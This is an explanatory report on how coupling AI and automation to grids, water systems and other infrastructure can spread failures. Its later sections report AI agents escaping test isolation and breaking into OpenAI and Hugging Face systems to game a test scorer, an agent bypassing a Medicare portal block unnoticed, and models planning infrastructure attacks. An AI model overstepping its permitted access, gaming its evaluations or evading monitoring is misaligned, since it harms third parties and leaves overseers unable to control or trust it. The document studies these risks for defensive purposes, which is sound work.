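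The company now releases such updates in stages and lets customers choose when to install them. If the first stage had covered 1% of the affected computers, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of 8 million. But staging delays protection against new attacks for the remaining computers, and it works best for faults that appear immediately. A forecasting model that fails only in a heatwave could pass every stage in spring and be in use everywhere by summer.

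### Two good controllers, one bad result

Controllers can also interfere with each other without any component failing. With an up-to-date reading, the room-temperature controller from the start of the report works with any gain k between 0 and 2. Now suppose the owner installs another controller, from a different maker, that corrects the same gap x:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k₁·x(t) − k₂·x(t).

Whether the temperature settles depends only on the sum of the two controllers' gains, which has to stay below 2. With a gain of 1.2 each, either controller works well alone, but together they make the temperature swing more and more widely.

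| Step | Gap with one controller | Gap with both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −2 | −14 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 19.6 |
| 3 | −0.08 | −27.4 |

The problem can stay hidden until enough devices are in use. If each device has a gain of 0.3, six of them have a total gain of 1.8 and the gap shrinks. Adding a seventh identical device raises the total to 2.1 and the gap grows. A successful trial with six devices would therefore be misleading evidence of how seven would behave.

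Grid engineers avoid this by agreeing in advance how much of each correction every power station will make. Agreement is harder when the devices belong to thousands of owners, and harder still when learned controllers change how strongly they respond. Controllers with different goals can also interfere with each other, as a selling program and high-frequency traders did in the 2010 flash crash.

### The Iberian blackout

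At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found no single root cause. It describes the blackout as the first in Europe driven by rising voltage.

The cascade involved reactive power, the energy in an alternating current that moves back and forth without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in a fixed proportion to their output. If a plant absorbs 0.2 units for each unit of output, cutting production from 500 to 300 reduces absorption from 100 to 60. The voltage then rises, and the plant does not counter the rise. If the plant disconnects, absorption falls to zero.

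For part of the previous half hour, operators had been dealing with a different problem, power swinging back and forth across the grid. They cut exports to France, connected more lines in southern Spain and changed how a direct-current link to France worked, according to Modern Power Systems. These measures stopped the swings but raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines tend to have higher voltages.

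The operators also had shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, but had to switch them on by hand. They had disconnected some during the swings, when the voltage was at times too low. At 12:32 p.m., only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and the collapse was too fast for anyone to connect the rest.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and the voltage rises |
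| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, cutting off 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz producing 727 MW disconnect |
| 12:33:17 | Plants producing another 928 MW disconnect in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, the last connection, disconnects |

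The disconnections protected the plants' equipment from high voltage, but each one removed some of the absorption that had been holding the voltage down. The second large loss came 19 seconds after the first, and the third came about one second later.

Spain allowed its main grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, and some power plants only had to stay connected up to that same level, which left little margin for error. Other plants were set to disconnect earlier than the rules permitted. Small rooftop solar systems, which grid operators could neither see nor control, also switched off as the voltage rose.

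Spain and Portugal both had automatic emergency plans that cut off customers to save the grid. The plans worked as designed, but they were meant mainly for a shortage of generation, which lowers the frequency. Cutting demand does not fix high voltage. Simulations by the expert panel suggest that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More spinning machinery, which slows changes in frequency, would not have kept the two countries synchronized with the rest of the European grid.

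The panel attributed the blackout to fixed settings, slow manual switching and weak rules, not to learned software. The blackout is still relevant to AI because nearly every component followed a rule that made sense locally, and some of the danger came from a successful response to another problem.

### RAND's simulated grid

*AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelly and colleagues, 2025), from RAND, models what might happen as more companies on a grid adopt AI. It adapts a game that other researchers published in 2020. In the game, generators choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which manage consumption for many customers, choose how much to use. Each player tries to increase its own payoff, but all of them incur a large penalty if supply and demand don't match.

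At each step the simulation picks one player at random and lets it change its choice, unless a simulated network fault has cut it off. The player usually picks the option with the best payoff, but not always. The probability of choosing option a is proportional to

exp(T·u(a)),

where u is the payoff and T sets how strongly the player favours good options. With T = 1, a player choosing between payoffs of 10 and 7 picks the better one about 95% of the time. With T = 2 it does so more than 99% of the time.

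Players with AI could choose any action, while the others could choose only actions close to their current one. The researchers limited them this way because they reasoned that people can't evaluate every option and tend to avoid large changes. No player used a trained model, so "AI" in this game means only a wider choice of actions.

The researchers gave AI to one, three, six, ten or twelve players in each group, and in another setting to six players in only one group. They ran each setting 50 times for 1,000 steps and measured social welfare, the combined payoff of all the players after the penalty for any mismatch.

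With one AI player in each group, welfare rose slowly towards its highest level. With a few more, it rose quickly and stayed fairly stable. The paper's text and graph labels disagree on whether the best number of AI players was three or six. With more still, welfare rose even faster at first, but in more runs it later fell to a much lower level. In the original game, where everyone has the full choice, no run that reached this low level recovered.

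Large mistakes explain the falls. If supply and demand match and a generator that can change its output by at most 5 MW makes a bad choice, the next player can correct it. If a generator with the full range of choices cuts its output by 60 MW, players limited to 5 MW need at least 12 correct moves to make up the difference, and one of them may make another mistake first. Other players with the full range could correct it faster, but they can also make it worse.

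Part of the effect may come from AI players having more chances to make a large mistake. If an AI player makes a large mistake on one move in 1,000, a 1,000-step run has about a 10% chance of including at least one when AI players make 10% of the moves, and about a 59% chance when they make 90%. Tapia and colleagues also suggest that players without AI act as a buffer because their own errors are small, but they do not establish the exact cause.

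Limiting the AI players to nearby actions made the game stable again, but the result was worse than in games with a few unrestricted AI players. On a scale where the low level is −100 and a perfect result is 0, the limited game settled at about −22, while the games with a few unrestricted players reached about −0.3. A looser limit might combine stability with a better result, but the researchers did not test one.

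The study also tested three other advantages: more frequent decisions, fewer lost connections and a stronger preference for the best option. None caused the same collapse. This suggests that the power to make large changes matters more than speed, at least in this game. The result does not show that adding every kind of AI destabilises a grid.

The evidence is weak. RAND released the work as a working paper without formal peer review, and the researchers could not fully reproduce the results of the game they had adapted. The model has no lines that can overload, so it cannot show a cascading blackout. It also uses only one decision-making algorithm. A real AI system might avoid the rare bad choices that caused the falls, or make large errors that this game leaves out.

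### Scenarios and evidence

Recent papers on interacting AI make broader claims, mostly without experiments. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes scenarios in which AI agents run parts of a future electricity grid and a welfare system. In the grid scenario, trading agents might make prices volatile by copying each other, keep prices high without agreeing to, or make markets chaotic because the agents differ from one another. The scenarios are meant to explore what could go wrong, and the paper does not estimate how likely any of these outcomes is.

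*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature on advanced AI in critical infrastructure. In one hypothetical example, an AI assistant at a grid company retrieves a document that an attacker has altered. The assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, a busy operator accepts it, and other tools reuse the same false information. According to the review, evidence on how AI failures spread between systems "remains sparse".

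Some of the patterns in these two papers have more support than others.

| Claim | Closest evidence |
|---|---|
| AI agents react together and destabilise a market or grid | Data centres with fixed rules did so in Virginia |
| Learning agents reduce competition without an agreement | Dou and colleagues observed this in an artificial share market |
| A fault in a shared model affects many users at once | The CrowdStrike update did so without AI, and Waymo's robotaxis repeated the same errors across a fleet |
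| Protective systems make a disturbance worse | Power plants with fixed settings did so in Spain |

The evidence on learned software comes from one simulated market and Waymo's cars. Cars in a robotaxi fleet share more than learned models, including maps and hand-written code, so even the Waymo case does not isolate the effect of learning.

Thapa and colleagues also argue that AI could spread failures as fast as software runs, whereas physical failures take hours, which gives people time to respond. But the Iberian grid collapsed in less than 90 seconds through conventional equipment. AI's speed would matter more in systems that still have slack, such as hospital scheduling or the supply of spare parts, where people currently coordinate by phone or email.

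### When faster control helps

Automation can also stop a disturbance from growing. The 500,000 chargers that could overload the fastest reserve could instead add to it by pausing when the frequency falls. If all are charging, they can free 3.5 GW within seconds, and most owners would not notice a pause of a few minutes.

Whether the response helps depends on the frequency at which each charger pauses. If every charger pauses at 49.9 Hz, the grid loses 3.5 GW of demand at once, and the frequency may rise sharply. If their thresholds are spread evenly between 49.95 and 49.80 Hz, each fall of 0.01 Hz within that range pauses enough chargers to cut demand by about 233 MW. The response then grows as the frequency falls, so it is more likely to steady the grid. Learned software could help by predicting how many cars will be plugged in, so the grid operator can judge how much of this reserve it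 can rely on.

The Iberian blackout supports a similar argument, because the manual controls were too slow. According to Power Magazine, the expert panel recommends that shunt reactors be controlled automatically and that power plants respond to the voltage itself instead of keeping a fixed ratio. Neither change requires AI, but a learned model that detected the danger a minute earlier could have given operators more options. A few players with a wide choice also improved the result in Tapia and colleagues' game.

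It is therefore plausible that AI can act as a stabiliser, but the evidence for this, like the evidence against it, is limited because it comes mainly from simulations and conventional controls. Both claims can also be true of the same device, since a fast controller with a suitable gain stabilises a grid but too many of them can destabilise it.

### Diversity, limits and separation

Diversity means that devices differ enough not to fail or react together. They can have different thresholds, random delays, software from different suppliers or models trained on different data. Diversity costs money, since a company that uses three suppliers has to test and maintain three products. One of those products may also be worse than the others.

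The differences between systems also have to be relevant to the danger they share. The Spanish plants that disconnected included wind farms, solar panels and solar thermal plants, but this variety did not help because all of them were sensitive to high voltage. Similarly, AI products from different companies may run on the same underlying model or cloud service.

Limits restrict how much or how quickly any device can change. A limit on how fast power plants change their output would have smoothed some of the early voltage rise in Spain. NERC recommends agreeing how quickly data centres may reconnect, because 1,500 MW returning at once could cause a new disturbance. Thapa and colleagues similarly recommend restricting an AI system's permissions, isolating it from other systems, requiring human approval for some actions and providing a way to undo changes.

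The most important limit for data centres is a ride-through requirement, which makes them stay connected during brief disturbances that the grid has handled correctly. This moves some of the risk to their owners, whose computers may be damaged or interrupted, so owners have little reason to accept it voluntarily. Six days before the 2026 event, US regulators ordered NERC to submit standards for such customers by the end of the year. PJM doesn't expect minimum ride-through requirements until 2027.

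Separation keeps a failure from spreading. When the lines between Spain and France disconnected, the rest of Europe was almost undisturbed, as ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* reports. But separate grids can't help each other in ordinary emergencies. If ten countries each had to cover the loss of a 1-GW power station alone, they would need 10 GW of reserve in total, over three times what continental Europe now shares.

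Applying these remedies only to large sites would miss some of the risk. NERC's draft rules would register operators of data centres and similar sites that use at least 50 MW, according to Wharton. A home charger uses only about 7 kW, but a company that can send one command to 500,000 of them controls about 3,500 MW, or 70 times that threshold. For small devices, the rules would have to apply to whoever can switch many of them at once.

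## How could this coupling contribute to a catastrophe?

A company that can switch 500,000 car chargers with one command is an attractive target, because an intruder who takes over its account can switch them too. An AI agent with access to the account could switch them all by mistake. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, uses "catastrophe" for harm on a national or global scale that makes the future much worse. A one-day blackout would usually fall short of that, but one that cut off water, food and medicine for months might qualify. No known incident involving AI and physical equipment has come close to a catastrophe in this sense.

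| Route | How it starts |
|---|---|
| Attack | People use AI to break into control systems, or subvert an AI that already runs equipment |
| Overreach | An AI agent goes beyond what its users permitted |
| Wrong objective | An AI with wide authority pursues a goal that leaves out something important |
| Slow dependence | People gradually lose the ability to run essential systems without AI |

Each route to catastrophe requires several steps to succeed, so a barrier that holds at any step prevents the catastrophe. Suppose an attack on a water company has five steps and each works half the time. The whole attack works about 3% of the time. Someone who attacks 100 such companies has a 96% chance of succeeding at one or more, but only about a 0.1% chance of succeeding at ten or more.

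Those figures assume that the companies are independent. If all 100 use a controller that one supplier manages remotely, and the supplier is as hard to break into as a water company, the attacker has a 3% chance of reaching all of them at once. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, quotes the security executive Rahul Madduluri, who makes the same point about software. He thinks AI agents would need to compromise only a few widely used providers to have a global effect.

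### Attackers who use AI

| Step | Barrier |
|---|---|
| Enter the company's office network | Access controls and prompt software fixes |
| Cross into the network that runs the plant | Separation between the two networks |
| Work out which commands would do harm | Differences between plants, and knowledge that only local staff have |
| Get those commands carried out | Safety filters, hard limits and interlocks |
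| Keep the harm going | Staff who notice it and switch to manual operation |
| Repeat it at enough sites | Different equipment, software and suppliers |

In January 2026 an unknown attacker broke into the office network of a water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and tried to reach its control systems. The attacker relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, in a campaign that also hit other Mexican government bodies. In *AI in the Breach*, the security company Dragos calls the case an early real-world observation of an attacker using commercial AI to target operational technology. According to Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers target Mexican water utility in AI-driven campaign*, the attacker failed to get into the control network and so never reached the pumps or valves.

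One failed attempt is limited evidence of how strong the barrier is, because a barrier that stops only half of all attackers would have had a 50% chance of stopping this one. The case is better evidence that AI can help with the earlier steps, including recognising industrial systems from inside an office network. Recognising them used to take some specialist knowledge, so more people may now be able to attempt such attacks.

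Attackers have already reached physical equipment. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* mentions hackers in France who manipulated supermarket refrigeration, spoiling food and starting fires, but it doesn't link that attack to AI.

The study in Yeni Şafak's headline comes from the security company Frenos, which asked ten AI models to plan attacks on simulated water and power systems. Three commercial models produced plans that Frenos judged workable in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. Among models with openly available weights, the best non-American one reached 36.2% and the best American one 5.2%.

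These percentages are weak evidence about real attacks. Frenos gave the models information that a real attacker would have to find, and nobody tested the plans on a working plant. Some plans left out critical steps or assumed access that the model didn't have. Frenos hasn't named the models, so other researchers can't repeat the tests. As a security company, it also benefits when its customers worry about attacks. Planning is only one step of an attack, so even with a 90% success rate at planning, the whole attack would work less than one time in 100 if the other steps together worked one time in 100.

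The gap between commercial and open models may matter more than the headline figure, because a company that runs its own model can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. Sabin reports that Anthropic has seen attackers switch to open models after Claude's safeguards hindered them. If Frenos's results hold outside its simulation, those attackers switched to models that are worse at planning, though open models may catch up.

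An attacker can also act through an AI that already has authority over equipment. For example, a tampered work order could lead a grid agent to disconnect a power line. Network separation doesn't block this attack because it uses a connection the company built deliberately. The remaining barriers are checks outside the agent and physical limits.

### Agents that exceed their scope

| Step | Barrier |
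|---|---|
| Get outside the permitted scope | Isolation of the computers the agent runs on |
| Continue without anyone noticing | Monitoring by the developer and by the organisation the agent enters |
| Reach a system that controls equipment | Network separation |
| Send a harmful command, deliberately or not | Few tasks give an agent a reason to touch equipment |
| Get the command carried out | Safety filters, hard limits and interlocks |
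| Keep running after discovery | The developer can shut down the servers |

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with their safeguards reduced. The models got around the controls that kept them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says an unreleased research model was mainly responsible. Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?* reports that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a shared message board, and 700 of them coordinated the attack.

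The agents ran code on dozens of servers and exposed a limited amount of private data. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data or service availability, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

Early coverage in Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass a test. Down To Earth, published after fuller investigations, reports that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked and how to fool it. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a good test result, and the harm to Hugging Face was a side effect.

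OpenAI missed several warning signs in the weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The behaviour first appeared in May. Fortune (2026) reports that, at OpenAI's request, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research looked only at events from 7 to 13 July, so most of what is known about the earlier months comes from OpenAI itself.

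Monitoring failed for longer in Australia. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information. The agent got around the block and retrieved non-public files. The portal was separate from Medicare's main systems, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

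Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the break-in happened on 19 June and that OpenAI first emailed about it on 10 September, 83 days later. The Australian agency had not noticed the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that it was "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that it might never have come to light without the email. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

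| Case | Role of AI | What the intruder reached | Physical equipment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican water utility | Tool of a human attacker | Office network | No |
| Medicare portal | Acted beyond its task | Statistics and internal file names | No |
| Hugging Face | Acted beyond its task | Servers, private data and credentials | No |
| French supermarkets | None reported | Refrigeration | Yes |

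The Medicare and Hugging Face cases show that agents can get past isolation and monitoring. They don't show whether agents can get past the later barriers, because these agents were looking for information and test scores rather than equipment to control.

### The dispute over Amodei's warning

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down. He accepted that the Hugging Face incident had hurt nobody and cost little, but argued that a more capable swarm that behaved similarly could be catastrophic. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes his worry that within 6–12 months such a swarm might take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked computers). Amodei put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

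Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* (2026) includes replies from two researchers who blame poor security rather than runaway intent. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" in a test environment whose security was "extremely lax". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the hack an example of negligence.

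These replies explain well how the agents got out, but they don't fully answer Amodei, because his scenario doesn't require malice. Software that breaks into a power company to raise its test score can do damage without malice. Misra says that the agents communicated because they were rewarded for it, which is a fault in training as well as in security. OpenAI similarly called the breach a failure of alignment (the match between an AI's behaviour and its developers' intentions) as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

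The practical disagreement is about whether good security would contain more capable agents. If Misra and Guerrero-Saade are right, companies could have prevented the July incident with methods they already know. Amodei expects agents to become too capable for those methods unless companies slow down. The incident can't settle this because the agents involved were capable but the protection was weak.

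Other experts doubt the scale of his scenario. John Thickstun of Cornell University told Gulf News that the best models need massive data centres, so few computers could host a runaway copy. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Sabin that attackers also have to pay for that computing power, "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, thinks an AI could get around this by renting computers from a company that doesn't know who its customer is. Thickstun said he would take the fear more seriously if there were evidence that a model could copy itself onto other systems.

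Even a very large botnet would consist mostly of ordinary computers. To damage a power station, it would still have to get into the station's control network and past the limits set there.

### A wrong objective with wide authority

This route doesn't need an intruder, since the AI already has permission to act.

| Step | Barrier |
|---|---|
| Developers choose a goal that omits something important | Review by people who know the process |
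| Tests miss the omission | Simulation of unusual conditions |
| The operator grants wide authority | Authority that grows in stages |
| The AI finds a harmful action that scores well | Limits on the outcomes that matter |
| Staff don't stop it | Alarms, complaints and a fallback |
| The harm is too widespread or lasting to repair | Reserves, and differences between sites |

Suppose a water company rewards a learned controller for lowering the average cost of the water it delivers. A valley uses 60 million litres a day, which costs €20 per million litres to pump, and a hilltop district uses 40 million at €80. The average cost is €44 per million litres. If the controller stops pumping uphill, the average falls to €20 and its score improves, even though the hilltop district, which used 40% of the water, now gets none. A rule requiring a minimum pressure in every district would prevent this,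 but only if the designers thought to include it.

The hilltop residents would complain within hours, so this mistake is unlikely to become a catastrophe. A mistake whose effects appeared more slowly would be more dangerous. If the controller's goal included monthly costs but not wear on the pumps, it might overwork them for years before they began to fail. Two hundred companies using the same product could then run short of spare parts at the same time.

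No public case shows a learned controller causing large-scale physical harm in this way. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's agents, which pursued a test score by doing things their developers didn't want. They had to break out to get the access they used, but an industrial controller might be given such access from the start.

### Dependence that builds up slowly

| Step | Barrier |
|---|---|
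| AI does essential work better or more cheaply than people | Work at which people remain better |
| Organisations that keep people in charge lose out | Rules that bind every competitor |
| People stop learning the work, and manual controls disappear | Required training, drills and equipment |
| The AI fails widely, or runs systems in ways that no longer serve people | Several suppliers, and institutions that answer to the public |
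| Society can't reverse the change | Laws, votes and remaining human skills |

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that a catastrophe could happen without any AI seeking power. People influence the economy and the state by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because companies need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of the work, companies and governments would have less reason to serve people. Losing influence in one area could also weaken people's influence in others. For example, companies that grew rich from AI could use the money to shape laws.

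Kulveit and colleagues suggest that, at the extreme, the economy might stop maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains that people need to survive. This is a stronger claim than saying that people could lose the skills to run these systems manually. A country that can't run its grid without AI has a serious problem when the AI fails, but it may still control what the AI does.

They expect competition to drive the change, because companies with strict human oversight would lose to those that hand control to AI. This pressure is probably strong in trading and weaker in water supply, where customers can't move to a rival. They also expect people to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon replace, so the skills could disappear before the AI is ready.

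A threshold of this kind is easy to miss because it can be crossed without any visible event. Suppose a utility has 100 people who can run its network by hand and needs 30 of them in an emergency. If it trains nobody new and 8% leave each year, about 31 remain after 14 years. After 15, about 29 remain, which is too few. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control similarly, as small disruptions that weaken a society's resilience until one critical event triggers a catastrophe.

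The argument is mostly conceptual. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while people were still needed for essential work, people would keep much of their influence. Kulveit and colleagues note that payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of US output for over a century, despite repeated waves of automation. They believe AI is different because it could replace people in nearly all mental work. A lasting fall in labour's share of output would suggest that they are right.

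### The outages of November 2026

It can be hard to tell which route led to a failure, or whether AI played any part. Several large American systems failed within six days in November 2026. The causes below come from CityNews' *Could everything be broken?* (2026), Townhall's *Markwayne Mullin Addresses Fears of a Cyberattack* (2026) and Protos' *LIVE* (2026).

| Date | Disruption | Reported cause |
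|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft's email and messaging services fail for nearly a day | A hidden fault from an earlier network upgrade |
| 13 November | The FAA grounds flights nationwide for more than four hours | An upgrade overloads old communications equipment |
| 16 November | Payments between JPMorgan Chase and other banks slow down | A software bug |
| 17 November | An internal network at the National Security Agency goes down | Scheduled maintenance |

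Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said he was 98% certain that the failures were not cyberattacks. He also repeated an unnamed technology expert's theory that AI had been rewriting code in old systems that couldn't keep up. Townhall found this convincing because the FAA had expanded an AI tool for planning air routes three days before the grounding. The transportation secretary denied any connection, according to Comic Sands' *Homeland Security Secretary Ripped After Offering Up Bizarre AI Theory*. IBTimes UK reports that investigators linked the failure to the installation of a router. The timing alone is poor evidence, because large organisations change their systems so often that nearly every failure comes shortly after some change.

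One senator called the cluster possibly "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world". How surprising the cluster is depends on how often such failures normally happen. If the country has 20 major outages a year at random times, four of them will fall within the same five days about once in 20 years. With 40 a year, that would happen in roughly two years out of five. After the first few outages, journalists also report smaller ones that they would normally ignore, which makes a cluster look larger.

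AI may still have contributed indirectly to the outages. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Guardian, names decades-old infrastructure and hurried repairs as the underlying causes. AI models now find flaws in software faster than companies can safely fix them, so companies make more changes and more mistakes. An investigator who looked only for the component that broke would record an ordinary bug each time and miss any part AI played.

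In November, people suspected AI, but investigators found ordinary faults. In the Medicare case, an AI agent broke in and nobody at the agency suspected anything. Either mistake could make an emergency worse. If operators restart a system while an intruder is still inside, the intruder can shut it down again. Operators who wrongly suspect an intruder may keep a working system offline for days.

### What coupling gives an intruder

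An intruder who already controls a plant's valves can cause damage whether or not the plant uses AI. The French attackers could damage refrigerators through conventional controls, so connecting a learned model to them would have added little to the attackers' power. A model that only receives data through a one-way link adds even less.

Coupling adds more risk when it makes an attack easier. An AI that controls equipment can act on false data or a misleading document, so an intruder may not need access to the controls. If a supplier runs the same model at hundreds of sites, an intruder can attack the supplier instead of each site separately. Coupling may also leave a company with fewer staff who would recognise an unusual command.

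AI can also help attackers target systems that don't use it, so a utility that avoids one kind of risk by not connecting AI to its pumps still faces this one. Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, writes in POWER that AI can find and exploit a weakness within 15 minutes, while infrastructure companies take months to discover and recover from an intrusion. His company has a commercial interest in industrial security, but the Medicare breach, which Australia didn't learn about for 83 days, is consistent with his point about slow discovery.

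### Would the older safeguards hold?

Manual operation works if the process is slow enough and there are enough trained people. Suppose a water company has ten crews, each crew needs two hours to reach a pumping station and switch it to manual control, and the reservoirs hold a day's supply. The crews can switch 50 stations in ten hours, but 300 would take 60 hours, and the reservoirs would run out first. On a power grid, people can't take over frequency control at all, so the fallback has to be another automatic system.

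Isolation worked at the Mexican utility but failed at OpenAI, where the agents were capable hackers and the company had missed warnings. A plant can often run without an outside connection, and its staff can disconnect it during an attack. Devices that depend on a distant server are harder to isolate, because cutting the connection could strand them somewhere dangerous, as reportedly happened to Baidu's taxis.

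Physical limits, such as the float switch on the water tank, are the most dependable of these safeguards against dangerous commands because nobody can rewrite them remotely. But each protects only one device, and half a million chargers, each within its own limit, could together exceed a grid's reserve. Bank transfers and insurance decisions have no physical limit, so they depend on software caps that an intruder with enough access could change.

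None of these safeguards prevents a society from slowly becoming dependent on AI. The society would lose abilities that include manual operation, and isolating a system from its AI is useful only if someone can still run it. Regular practice at manual control, which Bainbridge recommended for maintaining skills, would also reveal a shortage of trained people while there was still time to hire more.
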